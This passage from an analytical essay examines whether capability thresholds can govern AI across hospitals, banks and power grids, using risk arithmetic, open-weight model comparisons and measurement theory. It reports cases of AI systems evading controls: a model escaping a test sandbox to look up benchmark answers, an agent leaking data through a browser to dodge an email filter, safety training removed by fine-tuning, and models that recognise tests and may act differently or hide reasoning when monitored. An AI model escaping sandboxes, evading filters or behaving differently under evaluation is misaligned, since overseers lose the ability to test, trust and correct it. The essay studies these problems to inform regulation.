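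People also tend to give better models more work and less supervision. Take the two dosing models from before, one wrong once in 200 prescriptions and the other once in 10,000. Suppose a hospital uses the weaker model for 10,000 prescriptions a year, and its pharmacists catch 90% of the errors. The model makes 50 errors, and five reach patients. If the hospital then switches to the better model, extends it to 200,000 prescriptions a year and stops checking, the model makes 20 errors and all of them reach patients. The model now harms four times as many patients, even though its error rate is 50 times lower.

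Even that might be an improvement, because doctors make mistakes too. If more than 15 of their mistakes would have reached patients in the other 190,000 prescriptions, the hospital is now safer than before. If it had kept its pharmacists' checks, only two of the model's errors would have reached patients. So whether patients gain depends on how the hospital uses the model and what the model replaces, and the developer may not know either.

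*MAIAM* deals with part of this by scoring autonomy separately from capability. Its five-level autonomy scale runs from systems that only answer direct prompts to systems that can acquire resources, start other agents or change their own setup. The two highest levels push a system towards the strictest tier even if its capability scores alone would not. In the bank, this would separate a model that drafts loan decisions for an officer from an identical model that approves loans by itself.

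A capable model can also cause harm that nobody intends and that a weak model could not. In August 2026, according to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and looked up a benchmark's answers online. No user had bad intentions, and the model didn't make the kind of mistake that better arithmetic would prevent. More capability could well make such behaviour more dangerous, since a model needs skill to get around its controls.

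The premise therefore holds fairly well for misuse and for models that get around their controls, but it fails for many ordinary errors. A capability gate restricts a system once it can do certain things. Preventing ordinary errors often requires restricting a system until it can do certain things, as a hospital would want to do with a dosing model. A single upper limit cannot do both. Separate thresholds could, if each sector may also set a minimum, though such a rule would no longer be a capability gate in the usual sense. It still makes sense to take more care with more capable systems, but only if "capable" means able to help an attacker or to act alone, and not simply good at the work.

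### Does the gate cover the systems people use?

A company's gate covers only that company's models, and it works best when the company runs them on its own computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor users of the downloaded copies, screen their requests, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for the British government. Most of the companies' gates rely on those safeguards. Government testing doesn't replace them, at least in the United States, where the new voluntary review leaves out open models so far, according to The Next Web.

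The best closed models are still ahead, so a gate on them provides some delay. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a common index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 it was 93 days behind and still the best open model. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

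Other estimates vary with the skill and the test. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May 2026, but at about seven months on a test of reasoning about IKEA furniture. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* covers hacking, but its estimate dates from October, before the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8–10 months on private ones but only 4–6 on public ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. None of these figures is for dosing or lending, so a hospital could not assume that an open model is three months behind at the hospital's work, or behind at all.

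The most relevant comparison for a gate is between a restricted model and an open one with similar dangerous abilities. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) explains that Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares Kimi, the open model, with Claude Mythos 5 on three simulated computer networks. They performed about equally well, although neither completed the hardest network. Kimi did not refuse any of the hacking tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. So roughly five months after Anthropic's model appeared in June 2026, anyone could download a model about as good at these attacks, without the restrictions.

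AISI describes the gap as preparation time for defenders, and in July it estimated 4–7 months for hacking, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. How useful that time is depends on the sector. A cloud company might repair a flaw in a few days, while a grid operator may have to wait for planned maintenance before it can work on some of its equipment, which could easily take five months.

A model's size gives a little more protection. Kimi K3.1 Pro has roughly three trillion parameters. Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.5 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Many users would have to rent the model from a hosting company, which could screen their requests if it chose to or if the law required it. But this protection doesn't last long. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within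 a year or less.

### What an open-weight developer can do

A developer that plans to publish its weights can still change the model before release, as Moonshot did. The company had noticed that its model got steadily better at hacking during training. According to Maier, the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept general coding tasks, then compared the resulting model with a version trained with both included.

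The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of an attacker's choosing. It solved 90.5% of the tasks without the removal and 81% in the released version, so the removal doubled its failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the removal undid only about a sixth of the model's improvement over Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

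That safeguard is worthwhile because it doesn't depend on a filter that a user can switch off, but it is weak. Much of the remaining skill presumably comes from being good at programming, because finding a flaw to exploit takes much the same understanding as finding one to repair. Medicine could pose a similar problem. If a developer removed everything about how drugs poison people, the model would be safer to publish but quite possibly worse at advising on doses.

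Moonshot also had to decide how much hacking skill was too much to publish. The company aimed not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It argued that its model remained behind closed ones that had been public for at least three months. This bases the limit on what competitors have released rather than on how much harm the model could do, so the limit rises whenever a competitor releases something better. A competitor may also have judged its model safe to release because of its monitoring and filters, which the open model lacks. The skill can therefore become available without safeguards a few months later, even if each company follows its own rule.

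Governments could set a firmer limit. Baptista reports that in October 2026 China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. It isn't obvious how such controls would treat a general-purpose model whose coding ability makes it good at both. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) says that Washington debated a ban on open weights and decided against it.

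### Copies that nobody tested

A developer can test a model before releasing its weights, but people who download them can then train the model further ("fine-tuning"), merge it with other models, compress it, connect it to tools and upload the result for others to change again. *MAIAM* argues that an evaluation of the original is weak evidence about these modified versions, and cites several experiments. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model, with less than $200 of computation. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training even when the new data is harmless. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters might therefore unintentionally make it easier to misuse, without anyone testing it again.

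Closed models have a version of this problem, since some developers let customers fine-tune them. Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections that way. However, a developer that hosts the model can detect the change and cut off access. Fine-tuning may also make a model better at its job. If a hospital fine-tuned a model to advise on dosing, the original model's scores could understate the new version's skill at that task and overstate its safety.

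Tools can create safety gaps even when the model is unchanged. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an AI agent with access to email, a database and a web browser. A filter checks its outgoing emails for sensitive information. The agent fetches confidential data, puts it into a web address and opens the address in the browser, which the filter doesn't monitor. A gate that tested only the model could not have detected this gap.

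### Users who leave

A gate can also lose coverage because people stop using the gated model. Suppose its filters block 100 would-be attackers, of whom 60 give up and 40 download an open model that serves them just as well. The developer records 100 blocked attackers, but the gate has stopped only 60. As open models improve, we should expect more people to switch and this gap to grow.

Some honest users also have reason to leave. A hospital's security staff who test their own network will ask questions that look a lot like an attacker's. Exemptions for vetted users, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI offer, reduce this problem for people willing to be vetted.

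Other users may choose an open model for reasons unrelated to the gate, such as price. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with either of two Claude Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, calculated that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader on a common index and cost 60% as much. Open models also let an organisation keep its data on its own computers and be sure that no supplier will change the model without warning, both of which should appeal to hospitals. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) forecasts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation, which would include much loan processing.

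There is little direct evidence of how many users leave because of a gate's restrictions, so we can't assume the number is either negligible or overwhelming. But their leaving could do harm in some cases. If heavy safeguards drove a hospital from a closely monitored model that errs once in 10,000 prescriptions to an unmonitored one that errs once in 200, the gate would have made its patients less safe.

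A hospital regulator can guard against dosing errors better than the developer can. It can require a dosing test for whatever system the hospital uses, including an open model or a fine-tuned copy, because it can find the hospital and revoke its licence. A criminal has no licence to lose, so a sector's rules do little to stop him from downloading a model. The developer's gate might stop him, but probably only for a few months, until he can find an ungated model that is good enough.

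## Does a capability score mean the same thing in every sector?

A general gate depends on the first of the six premises, that one scale of capability means the same thing in every sector. Psychologists have faced a similar problem since at least the 1950s, because they measure traits they can't observe directly, such as intelligence, and use the results to make decisions about very different people. Two of their ideas, construct validity and measurement invariance, apply well to AI models.

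### What does a score measure?

A test has construct validity if it measures what people claim it measures. In the Oxford master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) points out that users care whether a model can do mathematics, because they may want it to file their taxes or price their insurance. They don't really care how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, which is only evidence of that ability and can be poor evidence.

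One common problem is contamination, which happens when a model has seen the test questions during training. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes this problem in a popular test of software repair. Every frontier model the company tried could reproduce human-written repairs that were in the answer key. The test also rejected some correct solutions, so a score could be too high or too low for reasons unrelated to skill. Kearns cites other studies in which paraphrasing a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed models' results, and doctors' notes vary far more than these questions did.

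*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 conference articles, warns that weak links between test tasks and the abilities they are meant to measure can lead to policies that lack robust evidence. This risk is serious for a gate because it turns a score directly into a policy.

"General capability" is especially difficult to measure. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a statistician can summarise many scores with one dominant factor, which looks like general ability. Kearns found that this factor appears to be mostly a proxy for model size. When a statistical model accounted for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the model fitted the results better. A regulator who relies on a general score might therefore learn little more than that a model is large, which is easier to learn from a compute threshold. However, Kearns used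 results from a public leaderboard of open models, and the pattern could be different among the best closed ones.

### Two models with the same score

Measurement invariance means that people with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. In symbols:

P(score | ability, group) = P(score | ability)

A mathematics exam full of long English sentences breaks this rule. Someone who reads English slowly will score lower than an equally good mathematician who reads it fast. The exam may still be useful for comparing native speakers with each other, but an employer who uses it to compare them with slower readers will underestimate the slower readers' mathematical ability.

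In AI testing, models take the place of people. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes giving human tests to AI models, argues that invariance can't be assumed even between two language models, because developers fine-tune them to different degrees on different data. One developer may have fine-tuned its model on exam questions while another put the same effort into long conversations. If both models then score 78% on an exam, the first may well have less of the underlying ability.

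Two quite different models can get the same total score on a test, even if the test is uncontaminated and measures each skill perfectly. Suppose a general test has 600 questions that require recalling facts and 400 that require calculation. A hospital needs a model for work that is 90% calculation, while a bank needs one to answer staff questions about lending rules, which is 90% recall.

| | Model A | Model B |
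|---|---|---|
| Recall questions (600) | 540 right (90%) | 420 right (70%) |
| Calculation questions (400) | 240 right (60%) | 360 right (90%) |
| General test (1,000) | 780 right (78%) | 780 right (78%) |
| Hospital task (10% recall, 90% calculation) | 63% right | 88% right |
| Bank task (90% recall, 10% calculation) | 87% right | 72% right |

The models tie on the general test, but the hospital should clearly prefer B and the bank should prefer A. If the hospital's regulator required a general score of at least 75%, it would admit A, which gets 37 of every 100 hospital tasks wrong. The models tie only because of the mix of questions the test's writer chose. With equal numbers of recall and calculation questions, B would have scored 80% and A 75%.

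Real models differ less neatly. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, examined a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, using the answers of 1,000 open models. They applied item response theory, a standard method in educational testing, which estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty b for each question. The chance of a correct answer is

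P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(θ − b)</sup>)

where a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. If its ability is one unit higher and a is 1, its chance rises to 73%.

The usual version of this method assumes that each model has a single ability. Paquin and Jain allowed two, one for science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) and one for everything else. The two abilities had a correlation of 0.965, where 1 would mean that they always rise and fall together. Despite this high correlation, when Paquin and Jain picked the best 50 models by overall score, they missed about 11 of the best 50 for STEM. Almost four-fifths of the questions are outside STEM, so the overall score mostly reflects those.

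Even a correlation that high can leave room for such errors. If we put both abilities on a scale with a standard deviation of 1, models with identical ability outside STEM would still differ in STEM ability, with a standard deviation of about 0.26 (√(1 − 0.965²)). This difference matters little when comparing a very weak model with a very strong one, but it can easily reorder the top 50, which are close together. A gate has the same problem because it needs the most precision for models close to the threshold, where a general score is least informative.

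Paquin and Jain call their test an analogue of measurement invariance because it compares groups of questions, not groups of models. Direct tests of invariance are scarce, and *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found no earlier work that systematically applied them to language-model benchmarks across languages. A hospital whose patients write in Spanish would therefore have little evidence that a model's score in English applies to them.

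### How uneven are current models?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, covers the coding agents that the company's own researchers use. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from August 1 to October 18, the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Both jobs are part of AI research at one company, so they have far more in common than dosing and lending do.

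The agents' success rate without help also doubled, from 23% in March to 46% in October, on tasks that would take a person two to four hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so better agents may not explain all of the increase. The same caution applies to the gap between monitoring and serving code, since researchers might delegate only the easy parts of one job and the hard parts of the other. According to a September report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company used an AI classifier to judge success, and people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

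A general score can work even if models are better at some tasks than others. If every model succeeded about three times as often at monitoring as at writing serving code, a regulator could convert one score into both success rates. The conversion fails when that ratio differs from model to model or depends on who uses the model.

People using a model can do much worse than the model does alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 UK adults were given ten medical scenarios. Some consulted one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than the control group. Many gave the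 models incomplete information or didn't follow their suggestions. The models' scores on exam-style medical questions did not predict these results either.

The models in that experiment are old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. But more knowledge would not have solved most of the problem, since these models could already give the right answer about 95% of the time. A nurse who knows which symptoms to report might get much better answers from the same model, in which case the same score would mean different things on a hospital ward and in a patient's home.

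In law, a model's exam score is a poor guide to how well it does professional work. GPT-4 comfortably passed a simulated US bar exam. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) later tested it and specialised commercial tools on 202 legal research questions, counting an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Lexis+ AI, which looks up documents in a legal database before answering, did so on 17%, and a similar Westlaw product on 33%. The Westlaw product hallucinated about twice as often as Lexis+ AI even though both were built for the same profession with the same basic method, and a lawyer could not have learned this from the exam results of the models inside them.

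*Finance Agent Benchmark* (Bigeard et al., 2025) contains 537 questions of the kind a financial analyst might get, written with financial professionals. Many require searching company filings. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, answered 46.8% correctly, compared with about 83% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. A bank that had read only the science score in 2025 would have expected far too much of o3 on financial questions. Newer models would surely do better on both sets, so neither score is a guide to what a bank should expect today.

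### A sepsis alarm in new hospitals

Epic's sepsis model, a much simpler kind of AI, is a well-documented case of a medical prediction tool doing worse than its developer reported. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, which supplies patient-record software to many American hospitals, built the model to regularly recalculate each inpatient's risk of sepsis. It developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

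*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021) reports an independent check of the model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. Wong and colleagues looked back at 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them, or about 7%.

The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Perfect predictions have an AUC of 1, and coin tosses have 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues measured 0.63.

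At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model would have raised an alarm in 6,971 stays. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, so about 88% of the alarms were false. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of the total. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom clinicians had not treated promptly, the patients for whom an alarm is most useful.

Epic objected that the researchers had left out the tuning a hospital needs to do before using the model. If so, the developer's figure applies only after local work whose quality will vary, which is also a good reason not to rely on that figure.

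Later studies suggest two reasons for the gap. One is that "predicting sepsis" can mean several things. Kamran and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, studied about 77,000 hospital stays at Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole stay, including those made after doctors had begun to respond. It fell to 0.62 when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For predictions made before anyone had ordered a blood culture, the model did about as well as chance. It seems to have been partly detecting that doctors were already worried. This is a failure of construct validity, because a score that partly reflected agreement with doctors looked like a measure of how well the model could warn them.

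The other reason is that hospitals differ. Lyons and colleagues (2023) found that the model's accuracy varied considerably among nine hospitals in one network. It tended to do worse where sepsis was more common and where patients had more other illnesses. A single score therefore couldn't describe the model's accuracy at every hospital, even though they were all in the same sector and used it for the same purpose.

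A mediocre predictor can be useful if people respond to it well. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to care with or without Epic's warnings, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. The median wait for antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the warnings and 3.0 hours without them. Epic released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

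The sepsis model was a simple statistical formula. A modern language model has learned from far more varied material, so it may cope better with an unfamiliar hospital. But it also has far more uses, and nobody can check them all in advance, whereas researchers knew what to measure for the sepsis model.

### When a model suspects a test

Most differences between test and use have ordinary causes, such as messier records, rushed users or different tools. A newer problem is that a model may behave differently because it recognises a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, from *evaluation invariance*, how far its behaviour stays the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested.

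AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the British institute's tests of unreleased models. In 96% of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

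A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it, so the 96% figure matters much less than how much the suspicion changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of test runs and never in ordinary use, and that it cuts corners in 0.2% of jobs when it suspects a test and 2% when it doesn't. The tests will show it cutting corners in 0.27% of runs (0.96 × 0.2% + 0.04 × 2%), about a seventh of the rate in ordinary use. If the suspicion has no effect on its behaviour, the tests will correctly show 2%.

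There is little evidence about how awareness of a test affects a model's behaviour. According to cheema, Anthropic's own audits found that this awareness seemed to shape a real choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic reported little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote down noticeably less of their reasoning once they learned they were being monitored.

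A test can overstate or understate what a model will do, and which error matters more depends on the gate. A hospital that requires a minimum standard should worry about a model that takes more care in the test than in routine use, while a developer that sets an upper limit on dangerous ability should worry about a model that does worse in the test than it could. A high score on a hard test of skill is fairly good evidence of ability, because a model can't pass by pretending, but a low score may show only that the testers failed to bring the ability out. A model can, however, pretend in a test of how it chooses to behave. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can both deceive and recognise tests may seem harmless in an evaluation and behave differently afterwards.

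In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models for a tendency to sabotage safety research and for how well they could tell an evaluation from real use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that this evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

### Are severe abilities different?

A defender of a general gate can accept nearly all of this and reply that today's gates test for a few dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons, rather than everyday reliability. Results from those tests could apply across sectors much better than measures of reliability do.

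This reply has a lot of merit. Someone who wants to make a weapon faces the same biology whether he uses the model through a pharmacy's app or a bank's. His victims will probably not be customers of either, so differences between the two businesses matter little. Dangerous abilities are also easier to test than everyday reliability. Reliability depends on how often a model fails across thousands of untidy cases, whereas a dangerous-ability test measures the best the model can do, and skilled testers can spend weeks finding out. Because there are only a few such abilities, specialists can test many models for them. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 frontier systems, in areas that include cyber, chemistry and biology.

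But a score can mean the same thing in every sector and still be wrong. Testers can't ask volunteers to build a real weapon, so they rely on substitutes, which can disagree about how dangerous a model is. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) found that o3 correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026), 153 novices attempted real laboratory tasks over the summer of 2025, some with language models and some with only the internet. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance.

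The second result still leaves reason for concern, because the group with models did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks and models have improved enormously since. But it also means that a written test can greatly overstate how much a model helps a beginner, at least for a while. A gate based on that test would probably take effect too early, which many people would prefer to too late for weapons of this kind. If a hospital made the same mistake when choosing dosing software, it could keep a useful tool from patients.

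The reply is weaker for hacking. Hacking skills carry over across sectors, because a flaw in a common operating system is the same in a bank as in a hospital. But the danger varies more, since organisations that are slow to fix flaws are more exposed, so each organisation still has to work out what a hacking score means for its own systems.

Automated AI research matters mostly inside AI companies, so a test for it doesn't need to work in many sectors. It is still difficult to measure. In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

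The reply is weakest for sabotage by the model itself. Sabotage depends on the model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, so the result of a test could change if the model recognises that it is being tested. Sabotage also depends on what the model can access, so testing it with one set of tools gives little evidence about a copy with different tools.

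## How should the cost of failure change the threshold?

A hospital could learn only how often a model fails, even from a perfect test. Someone would still have to decide what failure rate is acceptable, which depends on how much harm each failure does, how many failures the staff catch, and how much loss people will tolerate. Koessler and colleagues think it is more principled to set a limit on risk directly than to set a capability threshold. They suggest working back from the tolerable risk to a capability threshold, which takes only a little arithmetic.

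### From tolerable loss to a threshold

Suppose an organisation uses a model e times a year, and a model of capability c fails in a share p(c) of those uses. Local safeguards, such as a pharmacist's check, catch a share m of the failures. Each failure that gets through costs D on average. If T is the largest yearly loss the sector will tolerate, the gate belongs at the capability where the expected loss equals T:

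e × p(c) × (1 − m) × D = T

The highest permitted chance of failure is therefore

p = T / (e(1 − m)D)

Testers then have to find the capability level at which models fail this often. Ordinary errors usually become rarer as capability rises, so a model would have to be at least that capable. For misuse, it would have to be less capable than that level, and e would count attempts at misuse. In both cases, one threshold fits every sector only if T / (e(1 − m)D) is the same in all of them.

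The figures in this table are illustrative.

| | Hospital (dosing) | Bank (lending) | Grid (switching) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per year, e | 10,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| Share of failures caught, m | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Loss per uncaught failure, D | $100,000 | $4,000 | $1 billion |
| Tolerable yearly loss, T | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Permitted chance of failure, p | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 0.01 (1 in 100) | 0.00002 (1 in 50,000) |

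The grid's limit is 500 times stricter than the hospital's, although both tolerate the same yearly loss and the grid uses the model far less often. The hospital and the bank happen to have the same limit, so one threshold would suit them both for now. If the bank doubled its lending, its limit would halve and the same threshold would no longer suit both.

If the grid adopted the hospital's limit, its model could fail once a year on average, and half of those failures would get through. The expected loss would be $500 million a year (100 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $1 billion), or a billion-dollar accident about every two years.

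Making the hospital follow the grid's limit would also do harm. The limit would allow an expected loss from the model of no more than $2,000 a year. That would exclude both dosing models from earlier, which err once in 200 prescriptions and once in 10,000. Suppose the hospital's doctors, working without AI, err once in 200 prescriptions and the pharmacists catch 90% of the mistakes. Five patients a year come to harm, at a cost of $500,000. The better model would cut this to one patient every ten years, or $10,000 a year. Excluding it would therefore cost the hospital $490,000 a year, mostly in injuries to its patients.

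The UK's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives a good example of the same mistake. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* points out that a rule requiring the best available technology everywhere would require furniture factories to be as clean as medicine factories.

A strict limit is also much harder to verify. A tester needs about 300 cases in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 100 uses. For once in 50,000, the tester needs about 150,000. At 100 switching plans a year, the grid operator would take 1,500 years to collect that many, so it would have to rely on simulations that may not resemble the real grid. Drawing on long experience with systems such as aircraft controls, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that moving from everyday to critical reliability takes different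 engineering methods, not just more effort with the old ones.

The limit can also change while the model stays the same. In the earlier example, when the hospital extends the better model to 200,000 prescriptions a year and stops checking, the limit falls from one in 100 to one in 20,000, and even that model fails too often. The developer cannot work out the limit from a test score, because e, m, D and T all describe the hospital.

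### What do regulators tolerate?

The formula needs a value for T, and regulators in older industries have had to choose something similar.

In American aviation, worse failures have to be rarer. Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that significantly reduces safety margins should occur at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a failure that could kill a small number of people, the limit is about once in 10 million hours. The one-in-a-billion limit mentioned earlier is for "catastrophic" failures, which means two or more deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft. The FAA treats these numbers as guidelines that supplement engineers' judgement.

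The one-in-a-billion figure came from accident records. Judging by those records, aircraft systems caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. The industry aimed for fewer than one. It then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible system failures that could cause a fatal accident, and divided that limit among them (10<sup>−7</sup> / 100 = 10<sup>−9</sup>). A grid regulator would have no comparable record for switching plans written by AI.

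Nuclear regulators measure risk by the chance of damage to the reactor's core. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* gives the limit as one in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and one in 100,000 in France. Britain relies less on fixed numbers. A plant's operator has to show that it has reduced the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth, and the regulator judges each plant separately.

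HSE's general limits apply to the person at risk. For the public, they match the British nuclear limits mentioned earlier. For nearly all workers, HSE regards a yearly risk of death as unacceptable only above one in 1,000. A risk between the unacceptable and the broadly acceptable is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable. This principle would be stricter than the formula in our hospital example. Both dosing models are within the limit of one error in 100, but a hospital that could easily afford the better one would have trouble justifying the worse one.

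Medicine has no equivalent single number, because a drug regulator weighs a treatment's benefits against its harms. A regulator could approve a drug that kills one patient in 100 if it cures a cancer that would have killed 50 of those 100, but would not approve the same drug for headaches.

| Setting | What the regulator limits | Limit | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation | Each failure that could kill two or more people | About 1 in 1 billion | Flight hour |
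| US nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 | Reactor-year |
| French nuclear plants | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 | Reactor-year |
| UK workplaces | Death of a worker | 1 in 1,000 | Person per year |
| UK public | Death from an imposed risk | 1 in 10,000 | Person per year |
| UK major industrial sites | An accident that kills 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | Site per year |
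| Medicines | Harm relative to benefit | No single number | Treatment and patient group |

### Why the figures resist conversion

Converting nuclear and aviation limits to hourly rates does not show which industry is safer, because the limits cover failures with different consequences. The American core-damage limit, divided by the 8,760 hours in a year, is about 1.1 × 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. That is 11 times more lenient than aviation's limit for one type of failure, but nine times stricter than aviation's original target for all of an aircraft's systems together. A damaged core may kill nobody if the building around it holds, whereas a catastrophic failure in aviation kills at least two people by definition.

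Converting to risk per person also requires assumptions about how much time each person is exposed to the risk. Suppose fatal accidents happen once in 10 million flight hours and kill everyone on board. A passenger who flies 20 hours a year has a one-in-500,000 chance of dying in an accident that year, while a pilot who flies 800 hours a year in the same aircraft has a one-in-12,500 chance.

The formula uses money as a convenient common unit, as HSE does when it compares the costs and benefits of a rule. In 2001, HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. But it stresses that this is not the value society would put on a real person's life, and it uses higher values for risks that people particularly dislike. HSE's *Valuation of health and safety benefits* notes that people fear some causes of death considerably more than others. HSE knows of no agreed way to weigh a child's death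 against an elderly person's, or a death from cancer against one from a less dreaded cause.

Public reaction to a failure can also lead a government to regulate more strictly than the measured risk suggests. In 1993 four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay, on England's south coast. The historical risk of such activities was low, and Britain normally reserved licensing for dangerous work such as making explosives. After a public consultation, it still began requiring licences for commercial providers of adventure activities.

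Tolerable risk was never purely a technical matter. HSE traces the British limits to a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, whose chairman wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Bloomfield and Rushby call tolerability a social and political issue, and observe that people seem to accept deaths from cars more readily than deaths from aviation or rail. Koessler and colleagues report a warning from the AI Action Summit that numerical thresholds for AI can hide the value judgements behind them.

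A regulator therefore can't simply borrow another sector's limit. HSE based its limit for accidents killing 50 or more people on industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, and it warns that the limit may not be valid for burst dams or crushes in sports stadiums. We should be very cautious, then, about applying it to a language model.

### What an average hides

At their limits, our hospital and grid each have an expected loss of $1 million a year. The hospital harms about ten patients every year, while the grid has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion and otherwise loses nothing.

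The hospital is likely to discover an underestimated risk sooner than the grid operator. If the hospital's model is ten times worse than expected, about 100 patients will come to harm in the first year, and somebody should notice. If the grid's model is ten times worse, the yearly chance of an accident rises to one in 100, but the operator still has an 82% chance of going 20 years without one, which would feel like proof that the gate works.

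An average also treats reversible losses, such as a wrongly refused loan, the same as irreversible ones, such as a death. Bloomfield and Rushby give the loss of secret information as another example of irreversible harm. HSE asks for more stringent measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the consequences could be irreversible. A sector could do this in the formula by lowering T for irreversible losses or giving them a separate limit.

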